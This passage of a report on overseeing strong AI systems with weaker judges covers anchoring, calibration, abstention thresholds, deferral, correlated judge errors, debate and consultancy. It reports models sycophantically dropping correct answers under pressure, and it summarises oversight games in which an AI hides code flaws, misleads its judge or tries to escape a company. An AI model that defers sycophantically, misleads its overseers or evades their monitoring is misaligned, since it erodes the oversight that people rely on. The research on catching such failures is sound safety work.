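> share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions

Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems alone, so the limit was 7%.

The formula covers only wrong answers, though. A judge that marks by its own answers also rejects right answers that it can't find itself. In Zhang and Shrestha's averages, the weaker model alone missed 182 of the 605 questions that the stronger one got right, so this rule would have wrongly rejected 30% of the stronger model's right answers.

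Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, showed that the judge's mistakes can also influence the work it judges. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of twelve rounds, and the two best-scoring programs seeded the next round. Half of each score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then ran hidden tests to count the programs that scored well but were wrong.

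One task was to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. When the judge scored programs without first solving the task itself, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. The winning program joined the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch, and the judge cited the line that did this as a reason for full marks. When the judge solved the task first and compared programs with its own solution, the number that scored well but failed the tests fell to 0 in both runs.

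On another task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, committing first made the results worse, raising the count from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so programs with the same fault matched it and scored well. Gozel concludes that committing first makes the judge anchor on its own answer instead of the system's.

Gozel also found a cheap way to predict this, which is to have the judge solve each task three times and run the hidden tests on its solutions. This cost about 15 pence for all four tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task. It solved the range task only once in three tries, so its perfect results on that task may be partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range task every time and was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs even without committing to its own answer first. Two informative tasks are too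 few to show how often commitment backfires, but they show that a judge's general ability is a poor guide to its ability on a particular task.

### Why writing an answer first is not enough

Writing an answer first helps an overseer keep a right answer only if it hasn't yet seen the system's. Zhang and Shrestha tested a prompt that gave the reviewer the system's solution but told it to ignore that solution until it had written its own answer. On 421 questions that the reviewer had answered correctly alone and the system had answered incorrectly, the reviewer kept 55% of its right answers, compared with 61% under the ordinary review prompt.

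When the reviewers committed to a right answer and the other model was wrong, they kept their answer 143 times out of 144. When they lost a right answer, it was usually before they committed. Among committed answers that differed from what the reviewer had said when working alone, more than half matched the other model's answer. Zhou's judge could also see the proposed answer but did well, perhaps because it found the problems easy.

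Even an answer written in isolation is at risk if the overseer can revise it later. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave models a question, the evidence needed to answer it, and a message from another model. On 2,667 questions that the models could reliably answer from the evidence, the message led them to a wrong answer 11% of the time, and 32% of the time in the worst combination of model and test. In 77 of the 82 cases Gong and colleagues examined, the model had copied the specific wrong answer in the message. Having the model answer before reading the message didn't solve the problem.

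The models often had the right evidence. One question was which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, was from the United States. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. The model wrote that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then gave the same answer "for consistency". Removing the "teammate" label made no measurable difference, and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help.

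Permanently hiding the other model's message lowered accuracy by 1 to 22 points on three of the tests, because many of the messages were right. An overseer needs a way to use the system's answer without being able to rewrite its own in response, and selection provides one.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured how often models changed right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones. Four small models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of six simulated colleagues and answered again. The models changed 15.6% of their right answers when the colleagues were divided, and 62.9% when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

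Part of that difference may arise because the questions a model gets wrong at first tend to be harder. The colleagues also gave no reasons, and an answer alone may make a model less sure of its own without showing it why the other is right. The effect varied widely between models. When the colleagues all gave the same wrong answer, one model abandoned 96% of its right answers and another abandoned 18%.

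Qu et al. then asked the models to reconsider before finalising. Harmful changes fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when the models' colleagues were unanimously wrong, but helpful changes also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, when the colleagues were unanimously right. Reconsidering made the models less likely to change their answers, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

### A procedure for questions with one answer

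These steps suit tasks where two answers either match or don't, for example when the answer is a number, a choice from a list or the output of a program.

1. Try the overseer on past tasks of the same type with known answers. Count how often it was right where the system was wrong. If that hardly ever happens, a second answer isn't worth paying for.
2. For each new task, give the overseer the question and the source material in a fresh session, without the system's answer. Save its answer so that it can't change it later.
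3. Compare the two answers by a rule fixed in advance. If they match, release the answer.
4. If they differ, release the system's answer, unless a selection rule that you have tested on past disagreements favours the overseer's. Don't ask the overseer to choose.
5. Record the disagreement, and send it to a better-informed referee if a mistake would be serious.

The overseer's work is still useful under step 4, because its disagreements with the system show which answers to check. The judge described earlier disagreed with a stronger system on 186 of 1,000 questions. Substituting the judge's answers on those questions would fix 10 answers and break 160. Sending the 186 questions to a referee is a good policy, because the referee finds more than half of the system's errors by checking less than a fifth of its output.

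People can follow the same steps and have reason to, because they also tend to look for support for an answer they have already read.

### Reports and other open-ended work

Two reports on the same question never match word for word, so no simple rule can compare them. Someone has to read both, which reintroduces anchoring. The experiments on review, selection and revision all used tasks with definite answers, so their figures may not apply to essays, designs or advice.

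The overseer can instead list possible defects without changing anything, so a false alarm takes up a reader's time but breaks nothing by itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material, in a fresh session, and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model.

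The improvement may come as much from the second reviewer's ability as from its independence, because two reviews by that outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper, lightweight reviewer from another company did no better than the original model reviewing itself. Song lacks the raw output behind the original model's reviews, so those figures are less reliable. Even the better pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

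The overseer can also settle the parts of the work that have definite answers before reading the system's answer. The office manager could have added up the meter readings, noted that the request was for ten years, and listed the costs she expected to see, such as the pumps, electricity, maintenance and borrowing. If her total matched the report's, she would have confirmed it independently. If the report left out maintenance, she could have asked about it, a question she would have been less likely to think of after reading a fluent report that never mentioned it.

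## Using confidence to abstain or pass a case on

An overseer that isn't sure enough about an output can abstain from judging it or pass the case to someone more capable or better informed. Either way, it needs a measure of its confidence that correlates at least somewhat with whether it is right.

### Measuring whether confidence means anything

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. You can measure this by sorting verdicts whose correctness you know into bands of similar confidence, then comparing the average confidence in each band with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then gives 40 with 60% confidence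 and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 15 points and 0, so the expected calibration error is 9 points.

A judge's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not show which verdicts to trust. If the judge is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero. Confidence is useful for abstaining only if it tends to be higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

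*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how reliable AI judges' confidence was when they picked the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4-turbo matched the human choice 72% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned to its verdicts had a calibration error of 22 points. The much weaker Mistral-7B had a calibration error of 37 points and an AUROC of 0.46, so its confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Asking the models to state their confidence in words or numbers worked no better.

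The paper's remedy was to prompt the judge five times, each time with a few examples of a different person's past choices, and average the resulting probabilities. Calibration error fell below 10 points for both models, and Mistral-7B's AUROC rose to 0.63. These models are old, but the same measurements are worth repeating on a new judge.

A less demanding correction, temperature scaling, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. With T = 2, a 90% confidence becomes 75%. Someone has to choose T using cases with known answers, and that value may not work well on other cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fitted T on small samples for JEV, the specialised judge that chose well between two models' answers in Zhang and Shrestha's test. On fresh cases, the correction improved JEV's probabilities on one benchmark and made them worse on two. When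 there are only two possible verdicts, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged, so it can't improve a judge's AUROC.

### Chow's rule for abstaining

In 1970 C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when a classifier should abstain. Count a wrong verdict as costing 1, a right one as costing nothing, and an abstention as costing c. A verdict with probability p of being right has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the classifier should

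> abstain when p < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention penalty of c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 80%. An overseer following this rule flags an output if it is more than 80% sure the output is wrong, approves it if it is more than 80% sure the output is right, and otherwise abstains. Whether it is 88% or 96% sure makes no difference. If the penalty is above 0.5, the overseer should never abstain, because the more likely of the two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being correct.

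The earlier rule for single cases compared intervening with leaving the output alone. Chow's rule adds a third option, abstaining or passing the case on, and assigns it a penalty. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls that impossible in practice. An overseer that reports 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time will give many verdicts it should have withheld.

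The rule also treats the cost of abstaining as fixed, as if whoever takes over were equally good at every case.

### Training the choice of who decides

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a model that screens for melanoma but is bad at recognising a form without pigment, and has low confidence in those cases. Under Chow's rule, the model might pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

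They called their method learning to defer. In that literature "defer" means passing the decision to somebody else, which is what we have been calling escalation. The rule for passing a case on, in the form that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved optimal when all errors cost the same, is

> pass the case on when the expert's chance of being right on it ≥ the classifier's chance of being right on it

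Chow's rule is the special case in which handing over always costs the same.

Mozannar and Sontag's classifier has an extra output, "pass", which sends the case to an expert. Training rewards the classifier for the probability it puts on the right answer and, when the expert got that example right, also for the probability it puts on "pass". Suppose its best answer to a case has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has an 80% chance. Ideally, the probabilities it puts on that answer and on "pass" are then in the ratio 70 to 80, so the case goes to the expert.

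A classifier may do better if it learns which cases to pass on during training than if its confidence is compared with the expert's record afterwards. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the cases fall into two groups, the expert handles one of them perfectly, and the classifier can only separate the data with a straight line. If it first learns from all the cases, it looks for one line that suits both groups and may suit neither. Learning at the same time which cases to pass on lets it leave the expert's group alone and fit the other group well.

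Both teams relied largely on simulated experts, and the method needs a record of the expert's answers. Later research covers multiple experts and changing groups of experts, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). A weak overseer can still apply the comparison without training anything by treating the system as the "expert". The overseer should then overrule the system only when the overseer is more likely to be right.

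### Whose confidence to use

An overseer's confidence in its verdict is the most obvious signal to use, but it often doesn't account for how rarely the system errs. In the earlier example, where the system is right 95% of the time, a judge may feel 80% sure of each flag even though only 17% of its flags are correct.

The system's confidence in its answer helps show which outputs are risky. An overseer's flag deserves more attention on an answer the system gave with 60% confidence than on one it gave with 99%. But the system can be confidently wrong, and the overseer depends on the system it is checking to report its doubts honestly.

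Agreement among several overseers can reveal a case that one of them misjudged, but not a mistake they all make.

You can use any of these signals once you have checked it against known cases. With two signals, you can sort past cases by both and count how often the overseer was right in each group. A high value of one signal can't replace another. For example, the system may have had good grounds for its confidence even if three judges all agree that its answer is wrong.

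### Setting a threshold from a labelled sample

Suppose a break does nine times as much harm as a fix does good, and acting has no other downside. By the earlier rule, the overseer should act on a flag only if the output is at least 90% likely to be wrong, so at most 10% of the flags it acts on should be false alarms. This procedure finds a confidence threshold that meets that limit.

1. Fix the target (10%) and the risk you accept of choosing a bad threshold through bad luck (5%).
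2. Draw a random sample of the overseer's past flags and have a referee settle each one.
3. Start with a very high threshold. Count the flags at or above it and the false alarms among them.
4. Work out the highest false-alarm share that is still plausible. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, and a spreadsheet gives it as BETA.INV(0.95, false alarms + 1, flags − false alarms).
5. Lower the threshold one step at a time until the bound passes the target, then go back one step.

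Here is an invented sample of 500 flags. Coverage is the share of flags that the overseer would act on.

| Confidence threshold | Flags acted on | Coverage | False alarms | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 12% | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 120 | 24% | 5 | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 180 | 36% | 10 | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| 0.85 | 230 | 46% | 16 | 7.0% | 10.4% |
| 0.80 | 280 | 56% | 26 | 9.3% | 12.7% |
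| None | 500 | 100% | 150 | 30.0% | 33.6% |

The overseer should act on flags with a confidence of at least 0.90 and abstain on the other 64%. Based on the observed error alone, it would have chosen a threshold of 0.80. That would have added 100 flags, 16 of them false alarms. The error rate among those added flags misses the target, even though the average across all the flags acted on still looks acceptable.

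Choosing a threshold by its observed error often fails in practice. When Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4's threshold this way on a set of summaries, it met its target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with JEV, allowing it to lose up to two points of accuracy against a stronger judge. Thresholds based on the observed loss exceeded that limit in 40% to 50% of draws, and thresholds based on a pessimistic bound exceeded it in about 5%, with roughly 100 labels.

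A strict target requires many labels. Even with no false alarms, the bound falls below 10% only after 29 flags, and below 1% only after 299.

Flags and approvals also need separate thresholds. If the overseer in the 95% example abstained on every case it would have flagged, 98.7% of its remaining verdicts would be right, so it would meet almost any accuracy target without catching any errors.

### What the guarantee promises

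Jung and colleagues proved that a threshold chosen in this way comes with a guarantee. In their version, the judge picks the better of two texts, and a right verdict is one that matches the majority of human raters:

> P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that its confidence reaches the threshold) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

α is the target error rate, and δ is the risk that the labelled sample was misleading. With α at 15% and δ at 10%, at least nine labelled samples in ten should yield a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least 85% of the time.

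In a cascade of three judges, the cheapest model, Mistral-7B, judged first and passed uncertain cases to GPT-3.5, which could pass them on to GPT-4. On real chatbot conversations, with 500 labelled cases per run, the cascade met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 runs and gave verdicts on 63% of cases. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to judge every case. With an 80% target, even a cascade without GPT-4 succeeded, and it gave verdicts on 68% of cases at about an eighth of GPT-4's cost. A weak judge can therefore be reliable on some cases if it is allowed to decline the rest.

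The proof assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled sample. Jung and colleagues tested the method without this assumption by setting thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers. The targets still held in more than 90% of runs. This is reassuring about a modest change, but it doesn't cover the change an overseer should worry about most, the arrival of a much stronger system whose errors are harder to spot. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted cases, so a judge can meet it overall and still fail badly on one type of case.

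The method works well only if higher confidence means fewer errors. Three teams have built on it in 2026. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that GPT-4's agreement with people didn't always rise with its confidence, and they trained a small network to rank cases better. The ranking also gets worse when a judge must choose among many texts instead of two. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, therefore have the judge draw up a shortlist, then pick from it or abstain. If the shortlist contains the best text 95% of the time and the pick from it is right 95% of the time, the combined guarantee is about 90%. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about how confidence relates to the shortlist's errors.

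In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge model decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is below a threshold, it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains only if its confidence is still too low. With a 20% error target, searching raised the coverage of one small judge, Qwen3-8B, from 7% to 82% on a set of real search questions. But searching lowered the judge's confidence in 14% to 29% of cases, so the second verdict needs a threshold too.

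The overseer could judge a smaller share of answers when the system was stronger or the error target was stricter. When Qwen3-14B judged answers from the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it could give a verdict on every trivia answer with a 20% error target, but on only 46% of them with a 10% target. On HotpotQA, a harder question set, it could give a verdict on 53% of answers with the 20% target and 7% with the 10% target.

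Observed error stayed within the target in every configuration. The formal proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches for the best pair, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that accounts for the search. A 20% error target is a low bar for overseeing a strong system, because if the system is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 5%.

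### JEV and a stronger judge behind it

JEV returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. Li and colleagues tested it in September 2026 against 16 other judges, mainly on choosing the better of two answers and on checking answers against supplied evidence. They used the probability of its most likely verdict in each case as its confidence.

JEV made most of its errors when its confidence was lower. Across 4,850 judgments, it was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when its confidence was 1. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally accurate (94.7% and 94.4%). When JEV's confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate (75.0%, compared with 67.7% for JEV).

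The obvious policy is to accept JEV's confident verdicts and send the remaining cases to GPT-6, which judges each one without being given JEV's verdict. The last row of the table comes from a live test of this policy on two new sets of problems. Li and colleagues fixed the protocol before running either model.

| Test | JEV alone | Share escalated | JEV, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
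|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ordinary preferences | 92.8% | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, difficult correctness | 81.3% | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Live test, difficult correctness | 76.1% | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

Where JEV was weak, it passed most cases to the stronger judge, which kept accuracy up but reduced the saving. This required a separate confidence threshold for each kind of work. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, a single threshold chosen on a mixed sample gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 sample cases.

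Confidence did not indicate accuracy on general prose with no reference text. On 200 such responses, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched the human labels for false content 54%, 54% and 56% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 91%, 94% and 96%. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so no confidence threshold could have separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Confidence was also less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. JEV's error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more was then 7.9%, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

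TypeSafe sells JEV as a service and hasn't disclosed JEV's size or training data, so Li and colleagues can't rule out that the data included some of the test questions. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and list it and the US standards agency NIST as funders. Their acknowledgements don't mention TypeSafe, but OpenAI, whose model was the main comparison, gave them credits to use its models.

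In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania separately tested JEV on marking work against lists of criteria. They were less optimistic about escalation. When JEV was most confident and wrong, 96% of the verdicts from three inexpensive language models repeated its mistake. If the errors had been independent, about half would have matched. Even with the best possible thresholds, passing JEV's uncertain cases to those models gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

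The two studies' results are consistent. On JudgeBench, where answers are definitely right or wrong, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly used human ratings of quality, and on those, even judges that were more expensive shared JEV's errors. Escalating a case improves accuracy only if the next judge is right where the overseer is wrong, and the only way to check this is to run both on cases with known answers.

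### When the human raters are the weaker party

A guarantee that an overseer will agree with people is the wrong one to rely on if those people are worse judges than the system. Suppose human raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and an overseer agrees with them on 90% of the cases it accepts. Its own accuracy on those cases could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. If the system is right 95% of the time, the overseer should leave the output alone even though it has met its guarantee. We have already seen judges mark down models stronger than themselves, and an overseer trained to match weaker raters could do the same while still meeting its guarantee.

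But the arithmetic works with any labels, not only human opinions. An overseer can use planted errors, outcomes that became known later, or reference answers, as Badshah and colleagues did. In matters of taste, such as whether a letter sounds friendly, the intended readers' opinions are the right target anyway.

Better labels can still be wrong. Badshah and colleagues used a small language model to compare answers with the reference, so its mistakes count as correct labels in their results. Li and colleagues had a person recheck the disputed labels on 240 answers from a factuality test. Of the errors counted under the original labels, 10 of JEV's 30 and 4 of GPT-6's 32 remained after the corrections. For the hardest work, where nobody can supply sound labels, neither the guarantee nor the threshold establishes that the overseer is right.

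### Ten judges who make the same mistakes

Another apparent way round a weak overseer is to use several and trust them when they agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this adds. They had five small open-weight models compare pairs of answers, each with two styles of prompt, making ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors, which would be 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that always err together, was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

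> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

With n = 10, it gives about 3.5. This number measures the statistical information in the votes, not the accuracy of a majority vote.

As in Kim and colleagues' data, more capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

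Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of two-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.64% of questions, and fewer than 1% of their shared verdicts would be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they are both wrong on 4.8% of questions, and about 5% of their shared verdicts are wrong. The second judge's agreement then lowers the chance of error from 8% to about 5%, a much smaller improvement than if the errors were independent.

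An overseer can answer this objection by measuring agreement like any other signal, using trusted cases to count how often the panel is right when it is unanimous and setting the threshold from that count. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for the same purpose. Choosing judges for their independence alone is not a good substitute. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

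### When nobody stronger is available

An overseer that abstains should first look for more evidence, such as by opening a source or searching for one, because this greatly raised coverage for Badshah and colleagues' judges. It should consult another equally weak overseer only if past cases show that the other overseer is right on cases it gets wrong.

If the overseer is still unsure and has nobody to escalate to, it should by default leave the system's output as it stands. Mozannar and Sontag's comparison is then only between the overseer and the system, and on an ordinary case the stronger system is more likely to be right than an overseer that couldn't reach a verdict. As the melanoma example also shows, doubt is no reason to hand a case to somebody who would do worse.

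The default changes when a mistake would do far more harm than a delay. In the earlier example of an agent about to delete a folder, stopping was worthwhile once the chance of a mistake exceeded about 3%. If about 5% of the agent's deletions are mistakes, an overseer that can't tell whether this one is should stop it and have somebody confirm it. Agents that are already running therefore need their own thresholds.

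Whatever the overseer does with the case, it should mark the output as unassessed, like the unchecked claims in the pump report, and log the abstention. If most abstentions concern, say, drug doses, the organisation knows which kind of specialist to look for.

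## Questioning the system instead of overruling it

An overseer that suspects an error but isn't sure enough to correct it can question the system instead. It can ask for the reasons behind a claim, point to a step that looks wrong, or supply a fact the system may have missed. It can also bring in a second system to argue the other side. In each case someone other than the overseer writes the final answer, so the answer can still be right when the overseer is wrong. The office manager could do this with the pump report, which gave the efficiency at full flow even though the pumps usually ran at part flow.

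How much harm a mistaken question does depends on how well the system holds on to right answers when somebody doubts them.

### Why a question is still an intervention

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six language models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented. In one condition, every answer, right or wrong, got the same reply: "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." The reply therefore gave no information about whether an answer was correct. The models still changed 4% to 11% of their answers, and their average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.6%.

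In another condition, the models were told that they were wrong and given the opposite verdict, and they changed 15.5% to 34% of their answers. It is unclear how much accuracy fell, because the figures for this condition are inconsistent. Jittham reports that 19.4% of judgements went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which would lower accuracy by about 13 points, but gives the fall as 6.3 points. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and o3, are also old.

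A real overseer asks only when it has a doubt, so its question is some evidence of an error. In the earlier example, a flagged output had a 17% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for an average one. A system that gave the question the right weight would recheck its answer and usually keep it.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared different follow-up messages on the same 200 trivia questions. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered 119 of them correctly.

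| Follow-up message | Fixes | Breaks | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again, with "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong" | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 | 55.5% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| The right answer, with no comment | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| A wrong answer, with no comment | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

After the bare objection, the system corrected 15% of its wrong answers and changed 60% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, objecting to every answer would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 20% of the original answers were right.

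With a model like this one, a message that names an answer, such as "Shouldn't this be 12%?", works almost like an edit, though the overseer may think it has left the decision to the system. When the message named the right answer, the model switched to it on 70% of the questions it had got wrong. It also gave up 65% of its right answers when the message named a wrong one.

Sounding unsure can also bias the system's answer. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared endings such as "maybe?" and "right?" across 106 language models and found that the models agreed with users more when the users sounded unsure. A polite "I may be wrong, but" could therefore make a system more likely to give way.

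Systems differ widely in how easily they yield. Most of Tran's models were small, and all gave short factual answers. Phi-4, one of the larger ones, switched to the right answer on 50 questions when the message supplied it, and gave up only 8 right answers when the message argued for a wrong one. The systems tested by Tanveer and by Cuadron and Gupta also usually kept sound work after a false alarm. An overseer therefore can't tell whether questioning is harmless or dangerous until it has tried questions on the system it oversees.

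### Consultancy and debate

Researchers have turned questioning into fixed procedures to measure how well a weak judge does with each. In consultancy, one system, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge, who may be able to ask questions, decides whether to accept it. Many experiments assign the consultant a side, so that it argues for the right answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chose itself, which is closer to ordinary use.

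In debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, read each other's arguments and reply over several rounds. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a side. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018, reasoning that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. Double consultancy falls between consultancy and debate. The judge reads a separate argument for each answer, but the systems don't reply to each other.

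Debate can help with the pump report, for example. Suppose the office manager wants to know whether the new pumps would really use 18% less electricity.

In a consultancy, the first system explains that the old pumps are 69% efficient and the new ones 84%. Because the electricity needed falls as efficiency rises, the saving is 1 − 69/84, or about 18%. The overseer checks the calculation, finds it correct and accepts the claim.

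In a debate, a second system replies that 84% applies only at full flow. At the part flow usual at this station, the new pumps are 75% efficient, so the saving is 1 − 69/75, or 8%. The first system answers that the comparison is unfair because the old pumps would also be less efficient at part flow. The second says that the 69% is already a part-flow figure. The dispute now depends on whether the old pumps were tested at part flow, which the office manager can look up. She finds "69%, measured at part flow" in the inspection record.

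The saving is therefore 8%, or £48,000 a year at 25p per kWh, and the pumps take more than eleven years to pay for themselves instead of five. She settled an engineering question by reading one line of the inspection record. Without it, she would have had to choose between two technical arguments by how they sounded.

In a 2024 study that Recchia and colleagues describe, Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges and compared debate, consultancy and direct answering on many tasks. When the stronger system chose which side to argue, debate had no consistent advantage over consultancy in overall accuracy. Judges did better with debate when the system was wrong, but worse when it was right. That is a poor tradeoff for a strong system, which is right far more often than it is wrong.

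Many of the better results for debate come from experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, so the judge gained partly because the debaters quoted the text. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenton and colleagues found debate could do worse than letting the judge answer directly once the judge had the same material. An overseer who can read the sources should do so before arranging a debate about them.

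### What happens as the capability gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well oversight would work as the capability gap between overseer and system widened. Language models of different strengths played four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a system working against it. One was debate, with three rounds of argument per question and 20 questions from each of four question sets. The others were Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden culprit), finding a flaw deliberately hidden in a program, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

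They measured strength in Elo points, the scale used for chess players. Each model had a general rating, taken from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for how well it played each role in each game. The chance that the overseer wins is

> 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

where both ratings are for the game in question. Equal ratings give an even chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives 1 chance in 11.

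In debate, models with higher general ratings were better judges but hardly any better as debaters. This suggests that a stronger system gains little power to mislead a given judge, which would be encouraging. However, Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

Engels and colleagues then fitted lines to the results and estimated the success rate at a general gap of 400 points. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape game.

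At that gap, judges in debate beat guessing by less than two percentage points. Debate looks far better than the other games because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others.

The estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair in the experiment was 400 points apart. The models in these games tried to defeat the overseer, which is a harder case than the honest mistakes considered here. The study does establish that the effect of a rating gap depends on the task, so an overseer can't predict its chances from a general ranking of models.

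### How people use the chance to ask questions

Recchia and colleagues also tested a simple form of double consultancy in the experiment described at the start, in which people questioned a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. Half of the 192 people first read an argument for each of the two answers. They answered 73% correctly, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. They did better than the others on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

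In 72 conversations, a person reached the right answer even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together facts from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had switched to the right answer and argued for it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that stronger models tend to reason consistently from an early mistake, so looking for contradictions will probably become less useful.

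A second study gave people much more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, a freelancer gave an initial view, read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

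The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but reading a fairly accurate AI answer first did not visibly improve accuracy.

Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe. A wrong argument usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion seem more trustworthy. The office manager could confirm the electricity consumption, the purchase price and the 84% on the data sheet, and still be wrong about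 the saving.

The later freelancers too became more confident in wrong answers, even though they earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right.

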